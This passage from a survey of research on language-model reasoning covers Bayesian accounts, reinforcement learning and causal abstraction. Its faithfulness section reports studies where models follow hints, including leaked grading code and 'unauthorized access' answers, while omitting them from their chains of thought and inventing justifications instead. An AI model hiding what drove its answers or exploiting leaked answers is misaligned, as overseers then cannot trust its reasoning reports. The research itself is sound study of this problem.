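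The researchers also trained small transformers on artificial worlds of 100 true-or-false variables. In each world they chose 25 pairs of strongly related variables and made sure that the two variables in a pair never appeared in the same training sample. They then had the models estimate the probability of one variable in a pair given the other.

When each sample covered only variables close together in the network of influences, the model's estimates were much better if it first generated intermediate variables. It did about as well with steps it chose itself as with ideal steps the researchers supplied. Irrelevant steps did not help, and even relevant steps made little difference when the samples contained nearly all the variables or when the variables that appeared together had little influence on each other. For pairs that had appeared together in local samples, the model's estimates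 were already almost perfect without intermediate steps.

Locality is consistent with the experiment by Balesni and colleagues, in which models learned separately who Russ married and where his spouse was born, and could combine the two facts only when they wrote out the steps. But locality cannot be the only reason that written steps help, because they also let a model perform more dependent computations than its layers alone allow.

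### Inferring the task from examples

A model may also sum over hidden possibilities when it writes no steps. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, studied in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay the same. After "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 considered "Polish" the most likely continuation, although the prompt never mentions that the task is about nationality. Xie and colleagues describe this as inference about a hidden concept:

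p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

Bayes' rule determines how the last factor should change with each example. It multiplies each concept's probability by the probability of the example under that concept, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If "nationality" starts with a probability of 0.1, and each example is four times as likely under it as under the alternatives, three examples raise its odds from 1:9 to 64:9, a probability of about 0.88.

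Xie and colleagues proved that a perfect predictor of their artificial training text would give the best possible answers after enough examples. The proof requires each example to carry enough evidence to outweigh the prompt's unusual structure, since ordinary documents seldom jump between unrelated people. In their experiments, small networks trained on such text learned from examples. But larger networks learned from examples better than smaller ones even when both predicted the training text equally well, which a theory of perfect predictors does not explain. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account to large language models.

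For ordinary text, nobody knows what probabilities a perfect reasoner would assign. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, therefore tested transformers on tasks where they could calculate those probabilities. In one task, a random one-to-one mapping pairs 20 inputs with 20 outputs. Once the model has seen 16 pairs, four outputs remain, and each should get a probability of 1/4. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such mappings, far too many to memorise. Transformers with about 2.7 million weights matched the correct uncertainty to within about a thousandth of a bit. Agarwal and colleagues call such a network Bayesian because of its predictions, a label that leaves open how it computes them.

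*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) makes the task harder by leaving the type of rule uncertain. The rule might be a shift, which adds a fixed number on a clock with 16 positions, or an arbitrary one-to-one mapping. The first pair fits both equally well. A second pair that fits the same shift would be certain under a shift but would have only a 1 in 15 chance under an arbitrary mapping, so seeing one raises the probability of a shift from 1/2 to 15/16. A third matching pair raises it to 210/211.

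A small transformer came fairly close to these probabilities when the inputs were ordinary numbers. It failed when the numbers in each sequence were relabelled, even though the sequence began with a key to the new labels. A network with over 100 times as many weights did no better. Relabelling makes no difference to an ideal Bayesian, so the network had learned something narrower than Bayes' rule. Leading language models also shifted towards the simpler rule as evidence accumulated, but their probabilities were about 55 times less accurate than the small transformer's. This figure is rough because it is based on only a few samples and the top five token probabilities.

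### Beliefs in the activations

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for this kind of updating inside a network. They used hidden Markov models, which are processes that move between hidden states and produce a token with each move. One such process repeats the pattern 0, then 1, then a random 0 or 1 with equal chance. An observer who joins partway through gives each position in the pattern a probability of 1/3. If the first digit they see is 1, it was either the fixed 1 or the random digit, and the fixed 1 is twice as likely. If the next digit is also 1, the observer knows that this second 1 was the random digit and that 0 comes next.

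In general, let η be the list of probabilities for the hidden states. For each token x, let Tₓ be the table that gives the probability of producing x and moving from one state to another. After the observer sees x, the new list is

η′ = ηTₓ / (sum of the entries of ηTₓ)

Shai and colleagues call this list a belief state. It is only a probability distribution, and a machine would have to meet further conditions to be described as holding beliefs. For some processes, the possible belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next token of such a process, then used linear regression to read the belief states from its activations. The fractal appeared in the results, but disappeared when they shuffled which belief state belonged to which text.

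The network also stored more than it needed to predict the next token. In a second process, different belief states often lead to the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between belief states (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but poorly matched those between next-token predictions (0.31).

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) tried this with more realistic text. While a language model wrote, Jerpelea nudged its activations in one of eight directions. The active direction changed from time to time, as if moving around a ring. A new transformer trained only on the resulting text contained partial information about the ideal belief state (R² of 0.49). But a transformer trained on text where the direction could jump anywhere reached 0.41 on the same documents, so most of this information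 concerned which direction was active, and little depended on learning the ring structure.

These regressions are probes, so they cannot show whether a network uses the information they find. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) both probed activations and replaced them. They gave ordinary pre-trained models long sequences from hidden Markov models, and the models' predictions generally approached the best possible ones as the sequences grew. They could read the ideal belief state from the activations of both Qwen-3-1.7B and OLMo-2-1B. Replacing those activations in Qwen's later layers changed its prediction accordingly, but replacing them in OLMo had no such effect.

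Even Qwen did not seem to apply the update rule above. Dai and colleagues also compared simpler methods, and the one whose intermediate results most affected Qwen's predictions fits a rule to the last few tokens. They conclude that language models approximate Bayesian inference from a short window, even where a longer one would give better predictions.

### A test that models fail

A Bayesian who considers the order of the data irrelevant cannot learn anything, on average, from data it makes up. Suppose a coin has landed heads twice in three tosses. If every bias was equally likely at first, the probability of heads on the next toss is 3/5. Now the Bayesian simulates that toss. With probability 3/5 it comes up heads and the estimate rises to 4/6, and with probability 2/5 it comes up tails and the estimate falls to 3/6. The average is 3/5 × 4/6 + 2/5 × 3/6 = 3/5, the same as before. Falck,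 Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, call this the martingale property:

P(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = P(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) for every k

Falck and colleagues gave models from the Llama 2, Mistral and GPT families 50 coin tosses and had them continue the sequence. Most models passed when they generated another 25 tosses, though GPT-4 often failed. Failures were more common when the models generated 100. When the data were numbers from a bell curve, every model but GPT-3.5 clearly drifted. The researchers conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

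The test rules out only a Bayesian who treats all positions in the sequence alike. In the process that repeats 0, 1 and a random digit, an observer who knows that the random digit comes next gives it a 1/2 probability of being 0, and is certain that the digit after it will be 0. This observer updates perfectly but violates the equation, so a model can fail the test and still have the belief states that Shai and colleagues found. Failing is still a practical fault where order is irrelevant, as in a drug trial, because a model that fills in data for missing patients would change its forecast without new evidence.

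The models Falck and colleagues tested are now old. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to multiple-choice questions by asking Llama 3.1 8B to answer the same question repeatedly in one text. Its probabilities drifted for about five answers and then levelled off. Starting the text with a few independently drawn answers reduced the drift, as did additional training. Stable averages are necessary for the martingale property but do not guarantee it.

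### Gathering evidence and using it

In all these tests, the researchers chose the evidence, but in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026), the players chose it themselves. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. A player tries buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some unavailable in each round, and then guesses which one is biased. If button A shows red on the first try, the probability that it is the biased one rises from 0.25 to 0.9 / (0.9 + 3 × 0.5) = 0.375.

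*Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs* (ICML 2026) separates errors in choosing evidence from errors in using it. An ideal reasoner makes the final guess from the evidence a player collected. If it succeeds less often than a perfect player would, the difference is due to the player's poor choice of evidence. If the player's own guesses succeed even less often, the further difference is due to how the player used that evidence.

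Across eight models, extended reasoning reduced losses from poor use of evidence by 10.9 percentage points, but losses from poor choice of evidence by only 3.0. With extended reasoning, the models lost 5.1 points by choosing evidence badly and 2.9 by using it badly, while people lost 1.5 and 5.8 points respectively. A lack of thinking time does not seem to explain why the models choose evidence badly, since gpt-oss-20b wrote more text when choosing buttons than when making its final guess.

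Guiomar and colleagues also found that gpt-oss-20b's activations in one game moved from the wrong button towards the right one as the evidence changed, but only when the model reasoned at length. They didn't intervene on the activations, so this is a correlation.

### Reward training as reweighting

Reinforcement learning changes which chains a model is likely to write. Let π₀(r) be the probability that the base model writes chain r, including its answer, in response to a particular question. Let π(r) be the trained model's probability for the same chain, and R(r) the chain's reward. A common form of training rewards success and adds a penalty for moving away from the base model, so it tries to maximise

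J(π) = Σ π(r) R(r) − β Σ π(r) ln(π(r) / π₀(r))

The first sum is the average reward. The second, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's distribution is from the base model's, and β sets the size of the penalty. To find the best distribution, define

π*(r) = π₀(r) × exp(R(r)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this for R(r) and substituting the result into the first equation gives

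J(π) = β ln Z − β Σ π(r) ln(π(r) / π*(r))

The first term is fixed. The sum in the second term is another Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only if π equals π*. The best distribution is therefore π*, the base model's probabilities multiplied by exp(R/β) and rescaled. This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence.

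Suppose one chain in 100 is right, right chains earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and β is about 0.145, so that exp(1/β) is about 1,000. The share of right chains becomes

0.01 × 1,000 / (0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.91

The trained model usually succeeds, but it writes only reasoning chains that the base model could have written. Training also leaves the relative frequencies of correct chains unchanged. If the base model wrote a clumsy correct proof twice as often as an elegant one, the trained model does too.

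Actual training can fall short of this optimum, because the model learns only from chains it writes. If one chain in a million is right, a group of 16 attempts will almost certainly contain no right chain, which leaves DeepSeek's method with nothing to reinforce. Training can also have effects that the formula leaves out. The model uses the same weights for every question, so practice on easy problems may make the right chain for a hard problem much more likely, or it may make it less likely.

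### Whether training creates reasoning or selects it

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A base model that succeeds on 1% of attempts therefore has a 92% chance of solving the problem within 256 attempts. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with a single attempt, but the base models solved more problems when given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had made the models better at finding solutions the base model could already produce.

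Ideal reweighting never lowers the share of correct chains on any question, so it cannot explain why the base models overtook the trained ones. Training must have made correct chains rarer on some problems and more common on others. This is evidence that training not only selected among chains but also narrowed what the models tried.

Karan and Du (2025) obtained similar gains without training. Their method raises the base model's probability for each complete chain to a power, which favours chains that are probable as a whole. Lowering the temperature has a different effect because it adjusts the probabilities one token at a time. Suppose a model starts with A 60% of the time and then has ten equally likely continuations, or starts with B 40% of the time and then has only one continuation. Squaring the probabilities of whole chains gives B a share of 82%, while lowering the temperature to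 0.5, which squares the probabilities at each token, gives B only 31%. On several benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science, the method came close to reinforcement learning or beat it. In their survey, Wu, Li and colleagues take this as a sign that a model's ability to adapt its reasoning to a problem may come from how its text is sampled.

Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, added vectors to a base model's activations to trigger steps such as checking or backtracking. In the best case, this closed 91% of the performance gap between the base model and a reasoning model. The base model could evidently carry out the steps, but a reasoning model determined when to use them. Knowing when to check one's work is arguably part of reasoning well.

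Critics of the selection view point out that a model may reach a right answer through faulty reasoning. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses have a 23% chance of including the right one. Wen and colleagues (2025) counted only attempts whose reasoning was also correct, and found that the trained models kept their advantage even with many attempts. Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for much longer than usual, and it then solved some kinds of problem that the starting model had failed on every attempt.

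Even repeated failure does not show that a solution was absent, because a language model gives every possible chain some probability. An untrained network that chose evenly among 100,000 tokens would write any particular 1,000-token proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, but nobody would say the proof was already present in it. "Already present" can only mean likely enough to turn up in a reasonable number of attempts, which is a matter of degree.

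The two sides may also be describing the same change, one at the level of individual choices and the other at the level of complete solutions. If a solution takes ten choices and the base model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises the chance of getting each choice right to 95%, the model succeeds about 60% of the time.

The best evidence that reinforcement learning can create new abilities comes from tasks that require a model to combine skills. Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model invented operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to train it to apply two of them in succession. The model also got better at applying three or more. Training it to imitate correct solutions to the same two-step problems did not have this effect.

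Yuan and colleagues' model could already perform the individual operations, and it may have improved on longer problems partly because it made fewer mistakes at each step. But the training did create something new, in the sense that the model gained a procedure that works on problems longer than any in training, which is more than a preference for particular chains of reasoning.

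## Whether the written chain of thought produces the answer

Suppose someone asks a reasoning model for 17 × 24, and it writes "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408" before answering 408. It is natural to assume that the answer came from those steps. But this assumption combines three claims: that the model needed the text, that it used the text's content, and that the text reports everything that affected the answer. If the prompt also mentioned that a professor thinks the answer is 408, each claim could be true while the other two are false:

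- The model has to write something before it can answer, but a row of dots would do just as well, because it multiplies in its activations by a different method. It needs the text but doesn't use its content.
- The model could have answered at once, but it relies on the steps once they are there. If a researcher changes 68 to 78, it answers 418. It doesn't mention that it skipped its usual check because the professor's number agreed.
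- The model copies the professor's answer and writes that it is doing so. The report is complete, but the answer would have been 408 whatever the model wrote.

Faithfulness, strictly speaking, concerns reporting, but researchers often use the word for use as well. This accounts for some of their apparent disagreements.

### How a network reads its own steps

A network can decide whether a string such as 1 0 1 1 contains an odd number of 1s by writing a running answer after each digit: odd, odd, even, odd. Each new entry depends only on the previous entry and the next digit, so the network has to find these two items in a growing text. Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, found that transformers trained on step-by-step tasks develop attention heads that do this. Pan and colleagues describe a head that attends to "Step 4" when the model is about to write "Step 5". The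 text then serves as the network's memory from one forward pass to the next.

The network also has to compute the new entry. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (Zhang et al., 2025) identified feed-forward neurons that track the current state, which in the example is "odd" or "even".

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, studied when ordinary language models arrive at their answers. They gave nine models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?", with three solved examples showing how to write out the steps. They then trained probes to read each variable's value from the activations at every layer and position. In every model, the best probe for A was right at most 26% of the time before the chain began and at least 93% of the time during it. In one model, the probes read the value of a variable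 irrelevant to the answer with at most 44% accuracy, so the model may not have computed that value at all.

A simple probe could miss an answer that the model stores in a more complicated form, so Kudo and colleagues also copied activations from one problem into another. Once the model had written its chain, replacing the activations at the chain's later steps changed the answer, while replacing those at the question did not. This is good evidence that the model used its chain. Kudo and colleagues make the stronger claim that the chains are "faithful reflections of the model's internal computation". That may be right for these problems, but they are sums with no hints or distractions, so there is little that a chain could omit.

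The numbers in a chain of thought can matter much more than the words around them. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that removing everything except numbers and symbols from the chains had little effect on performance. Replacing each intermediate number with a single special token improved results on one set of multiplication problems but worsened them on a task with larger numbers.

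A network can therefore use its text differently from how a reader would. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes reasoning tokens, which carry the state of a computation from one pass to the next, from reasoning text, which is the same tokens read as English. If a network learned to write "banana" for 340, the word would carry the intermediate result just as well as the number, but a reader would not know what it meant.

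### Hints that chains leave out

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether chains of thought include what influenced the answer. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a particular answer. When a hint had influenced the answer, it appeared in Claude's chain 25% of the time and in R1's 39% of the time. For a group of more troubling hints, including one that offered the answer through "unauthorized access", the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The chains that left out the hint were longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

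The researchers also trained Claude in settings that rewarded it for choosing wrong answers suggested by hints. It learned to do so more than 99% of the time, but in most of these settings its chain of thought mentioned using the hints less than 2% of the time. Often the chain instead contained a made-up argument for the wrong answer. A correct explanation of how the model got its answer would have earned no extra reward.

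Training models to reason seems to make them more likely to report what influenced their answers, even though the training usually rewards only the answer. *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports that, in a similar test, R1 described the influence of a professor's opinion 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. Anthropic found that Claude's reporting improved at first with further training on difficult mathematics and programming problems, then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

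In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the hint test on 12 reasoning models with public weights. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the chains acknowledged them in about 70% of these. The rate ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was only weakly related to model size. The chains acknowledged hints that claimed unauthorised access in 79% of cases, but hints that made a claim about the model's own earlier answer in only 36%.

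R1 scored 75% in Young's test, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. Young's hints were more explicit, and the two tests may have used different versions of R1. The scores also likely differ because a second language model judges whether a chain acknowledges the hint, and judges disagree. Young (2026) classified the same cases by three methods in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, and the overall results differed by up to 13 percentage points.

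One of R1's chains shows why it is hard to judge whether a chain acknowledges a hint. In the question, a competent patient refuses insulin, and R1 repeatedly concludes that the hospital should respect her decision, which is option C. It notices leaked grading code that gives B as the answer, writes that it shouldn't rely on the code, returns to C, and finally answers B with a new justification. One judge counted this as acknowledging the hint because the chain discusses the code and the final answer matches it. Another did not, because R1 wrote that it shouldn't use the code.

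In 2026, researchers ran the test on thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and every model still followed some wrong hints. The GPT-5.6 models followed them unusually often and rarely mentioned them. But OpenAI shows users only a summary of the chain of thought, and the summary may leave out a hint that the chain mentions.

### Influence without a mention

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a chain that leaves something out may be incomplete without being unfaithful, since a network performs a huge number of operations in parallel and no short text could describe them all. They tested three small models and counted how often at least one of several chains mentioned the hint. With one type of hint, this rate rose to nearly 90% for Google's Gemma-3-4b over 16 attempts. They take such increases as evidence that the chains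 were incomplete rather than unfaithful.

This is weak evidence, because the figure will rise with the number of attempts if a model mentions the hint even occasionally. If each chain independently has a 13% chance of mentioning it, there is an 89% chance that at least one of 16 will (1 − 0.87¹⁶). A user who reads one chain still has only a 13% chance of learning about the hint. With two other types of hint, extra attempts made little difference.

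Zaman and Srivastava's other argument is stronger. A chain that omits the hint can still carry the hint's influence to the answer, so it is not necessarily a justification for an answer the model has already chosen. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* demonstrates this with a 14-billion-weight version of R1. The researchers took chains that ended in a hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the first few sentences into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The model tended to give the wrong answer more often when they copied more sentences.

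The chain's content therefore influenced the answer. But any chain that leads to a wrong answer might have this effect, so copying sentences alone does not show that the hint shaped them. The researchers also compared token probabilities with and without the hint, and found that the sentences that most promoted the hinted answer tended to be the ones the hint had made more likely. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that the hint slightly changes which facts the model brings up and whether it rechecks a doubtful step. Training would do little to encourage the model to mention the hint, since mentioning it seldom helps the model find the answer.

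### Contradictory answers

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unreported influences without adding hints. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts. In one chain, it correctly reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. The correct answer to the reversed question was "yes", but the model answered "no" in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these, it argued that the comparison is not meaningful for places on different continents.

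The researchers tested 15 models on 4,834 such pairs, with ten attempts at each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- The model leaned towards "yes" or towards "no" on similar questions.
- The question it answered worse was the one whose correct answer went against this tendency.

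By this standard, 13.5% of GPT-4o-mini's pairs were unfaithful, compared with 0.37% of DeepSeek-R1's and 0.04% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's with a budget of 1,024 reasoning tokens. With 64,000 tokens, Claude had a slightly higher rate and sometimes made up reasons to answer questions it had declined with the smaller budget. Rewording a question might also lead a model to recall different facts, and so contradict itself without any hidden preference for "yes" or "no". But probes could partly detect the preference in the activations before the chain began, which suggests that some chains justify an answer the model already favoured.

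Claude's 0.04% is compatible with its 25% in the hint test. Anthropic counted only cases in which a hint had influenced the answer, while Arcuschin and colleagues counted every pair they asked about, including the many on which the model had no strong bias. The low figure shows that reasoning models rarely contradict themselves in this way, but not how often they would report a bias if they had one.

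### Editing the chain

Another way to test whether a model uses its chain of thought is to change the chain. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains off after each sentence and had the model answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer after three sentences of a ten-sentence chain as after all ten, the last seven probably did not produce it. Lanham and colleagues point out that reasoning written after the fact isn't necessarily unfaithful, since it might still describe correctly how the model reached its answer, as a mathematician can write up a proof after finding it.

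von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, made seven kinds of edit to the chains of nine reasoning models. They chose problems that all nine could solve, edited each chain at one of five points, and had the model continue it eight times. In one problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a number that is 12 less than nine times the original. The answer is 64, since 564 = 576 − 12. The edits to such a chain included random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia, a faulty step and an invented mathematical rule.

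In most cases, the models still gave the right answer in at least five of the eight continuations. Edits near the beginning did more damage, and larger models recovered better. The models more likely noticed and corrected the faulty steps than ignored the chain, because many edits led to expressions of doubt such as "wait", and irrelevant or misleading insertions could more than triple the length of the chain. Reasoning models are also much better than older models at finding mistakes. In a separate test on multi-step arithmetic, OpenAI's o3 located the first error in a chain 91% of the time, compared with 44% for GPT-4.

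A correct answer after the chain is edited is therefore poor evidence that the chain has no effect. A changed answer is more informative, as in the Tower of Hanoi study, where corrupting the models' written checks affected their accuracy.

Accuracy fell in von Recum and colleagues' experiment when another language model reworded the chain while keeping its content. The paraphrase had removed many expressions of doubt. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* reduced arithmetic chains to numbers and symbols and found that wording mattered little, but those chains followed a fixed procedure. A reasoning model has to decide when to check its work, and a word like "wait" can make a check more likely.

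In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested which sentences in a chain of thought most influence the final answer. They replaced a sentence with one that had a different meaning, had the model continue from there many times, and compared the final answers. The most influential sentences were typically those that set out a plan or backtracked from an earlier step.

### Models trained on the wrong steps

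Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, found that a chain of thought can help even when its steps belong to another problem. They trained networks from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Some of the training examples included the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm that keeps a list of squares to explore and always picks the one with the lowest estimated total distance from start to goal. For one network, they shuffled these steps among the mazes, so each maze came with a correct path but another maze's search steps.

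| What the network learned to write before the path | Correct paths (%) | Correct paths after reinforcement learning (%) | Correct paths with valid steps before reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 | Not reported | Not applicable |
| Search steps for the same maze | 79.9 | 89.6 | 97.7 |
| Search steps for another maze | 83.3 | 99.5 | 0 |

These figures are for new mazes of the same type as those in training. The network trained on shuffled steps did far better than the network that wrote only the path, so in some sense it depended on its text. But it cannot have found the path by following those steps as A* would, because they were not a valid search of the maze. The extra tokens may have given it more room to compute in parallel, as filler dots can.

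Networks trained on valid steps did not always produce valid steps when they found a correct path. In the table, 97.7% of the correct paths came with a fully valid search, but on the hardest mazes in another test, only about half did. Reinforcement learning could lower this share. With it, one network trained on a different type of maze improved from 40.8% to 63.7% on one test, while the share of its correct paths with valid steps fell from 89% to 52%. The standard is strict, because one illegal step makes the whole search invalid even if the network used the other steps to find the path.

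The experiment proves that a chain can be useful without meaning what it appears to mean, but it does not prove that the chains of large reasoning models are like this. These networks were trained on a single task with deliberately irrelevant steps, whereas a large model learns from a great deal of text in which the steps do lead to the conclusion. Valmeekam and colleagues report largely consistent results after further training an existing model, Qwen3 8B, on mazes, but that training also taught the model to write irrelevant steps.

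*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) concludes that chains of thought are not records of thinking. One of its examples is the "aha" that DeepSeek highlighted in a chain of thought by R1-Zero. When a person says "aha", something has usually changed in their mind, but after a model writes it, the next forward pass differs from the last only because the text is one token longer.

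This is true, but the extra token can still change what the model does next. Bogdan and colleagues' results suggest that sentences in which a model reconsiders a step are among the most influential. Kambhampati and colleagues also limit their claim to whether users can interpret the text, and exclude research on how the tokens help the model. Their argument is much stronger against reading a chain as a reliable account of the model's reasoning than against the claim that models compute with the text they write.

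### Tasks that require the text

A common reply to the evidence that chains of thought are unfaithful is that they matter most when a model cannot do a task without them. Anthropic acknowledges that its questions were too easy to require a chain, and that on harder tasks a model might have to reveal its reasoning. A commenter on the forum post *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* adds that a model can follow a hint within a single forward pass, but would have to write out reasoning that takes many steps, each depending on earlier ones.

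A 2025 analysis of 20 benchmarks by Sprague and colleagues, which Pan and colleagues cite, independently supports the idea that the hint tests used unsuitable questions. It found that prompting models to write out their steps helped mainly with mathematics and symbolic logic. Written steps often make almost no difference on knowledge-heavy questions like those in MMLU, which both Anthropic and Young used. Harder questions alone would not fix the tests, because a hint that gives away the answer makes the reasoning unnecessary. Anthropic found that chains mentioned the hint less often when the question was harder.

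The reply works best for tasks such as composing a very long list of permutations, where a network of fixed depth probably has to pass intermediate results through its text. Even there, the results could be unreadable to people, and the text could omit something that affected a choice along the way. A model that needs the text must therefore use the tokens, but they may not fully report its reasoning. Fewer tasks are also coming to require text for at least some models, since GPT-6 Astra can already answer some five- or six-step questions without writing anything.

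Most of the definitions don't require a model to report everything that influenced its answer. Nwadike and colleagues require intermediate results that determine the next step and when to stop, but the model doesn't have to mention a hint such as a professor's opinion. Kempt and Lavie's argument depends on the model using its own text, as the models in Kudo and colleagues' experiment did. Omissions matter more for Boghossian's taking condition, because a model that got its answer from the hint rather than from its stated premises did not draw its conclusion for the reasons it wrote down.

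## When a network can be said to carry out an algorithm

Several definitions of reasoning require a model to follow a particular procedure, such as a rule of logic or a search. Researchers often report that a network follows one, for example that it climbs a tree from the goal or passes a number from one variable to the next. But a network contains only numbers and operations on them, so researchers have to decide which numbers stand for which steps of the procedure. If they can choose freely, we may learn nothing about the network from their report.

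### Rocks and programs

In 1988, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that if carrying out a computation only requires a mapping from physical states to computational ones, every complex physical system carries out every computation. Suppose a rock warming in the sun passes through four slightly different states in four seconds, and a program switches a lamp on, off, on and off. If we let the rock's first and third states stand for "on" and the other two for "off", the rock has run the program by that standard.

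David Chalmers replied in 1996 that the mapping must also hold for states that did not occur. A program with a stop button would have done something else had someone pressed it, and nothing in the rock corresponds to that. Chalmers also required the parts of a computational state to correspond to separate parts of the physical system, with matching causal relations between them. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) makes this reply more precise using causal abstraction, a theory that researchers also use to test claims about neural networks.

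### Swapping a partial sum

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm and changing the matching activations always give matching results. In symbols,

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)) for every intervention i that the mapping covers

Here L is the network and H is the algorithm. Lᵢ is the network after intervention i, and ω(i) is the corresponding change to the algorithm. "Run" gives the values of all the variables, and τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's. In the simplest version, each variable in the algorithm has its own group of neurons, and some neurons may not belong to any group.

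*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y, stores the result at one location, and then adds z. To test this, a researcher runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and records the activations at that location, which should encode 9. The researcher then runs the network on (1, 2, 3) and inserts the recorded activations at the same location. If the hypothesis is right, the network adds 3 to 9 and outputs 12 instead of 6.

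That answer alone would not prove the hypothesis, because with these inputs, the sum of any two of the numbers would also give 12. Activations from a run on (4, 6, 9) would distinguish these possibilities.

| What the location holds | Answer to (1, 2, 3) after inserting activations from (4, 5, 6) | Answer after inserting activations from (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
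| x | 9 | 9 |
| x + y | 12 | 13 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| y + z | 12 | 16 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 19 |

The definition therefore requires the results to match for every pair of inputs. With three numbers from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs. For larger problems, researchers test a sample and report the percentage of swaps that give the predicted answer.

A network can fail this test. Geiger, Lu and colleagues applied it to two networks that judged whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences with words such as "every", "no" and "not". A network based on the language model BERT, which got 88% of the judgements right, partly matched an algorithm that works through the sentences phrase by phrase. A simpler network, which got 46% right, showed no such match.

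In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) tried the addition example on a real language model, GPT-2 small. They trained it until it could add three numbers from 1 to 10 perfectly, then looked for each number and each partial sum in its 12 layers. Up to layer 4, the model held the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 it held only the total. In between, x + y fitted better than the other partial sums, probably because the model has access to x when it processes y, but not yet to z. But x + y still fitted only some of the swaps. The researchers conclude that the model represents different quantities for different inputs, so no single one of these simple algorithms describes it fully.

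Pîslar and colleagues looked for the partial sum in combinations of neurons, because networks usually spread information over many neurons. If one neuron holds a + b and another holds a − b, neither holds a, but half their sum is a. To change a from 3 to 5 while keeping b at 1, a researcher has to change the two neurons from 4 and 2 to 6 and 4. A method called distributed alignment search trains a rotation of the activations to find such combinations. The method makes the tests far more useful, but it also lets researchers choose from a huge number of mappings.

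### When the mapping does the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if researchers may use any reversible mapping, however complicated, then any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

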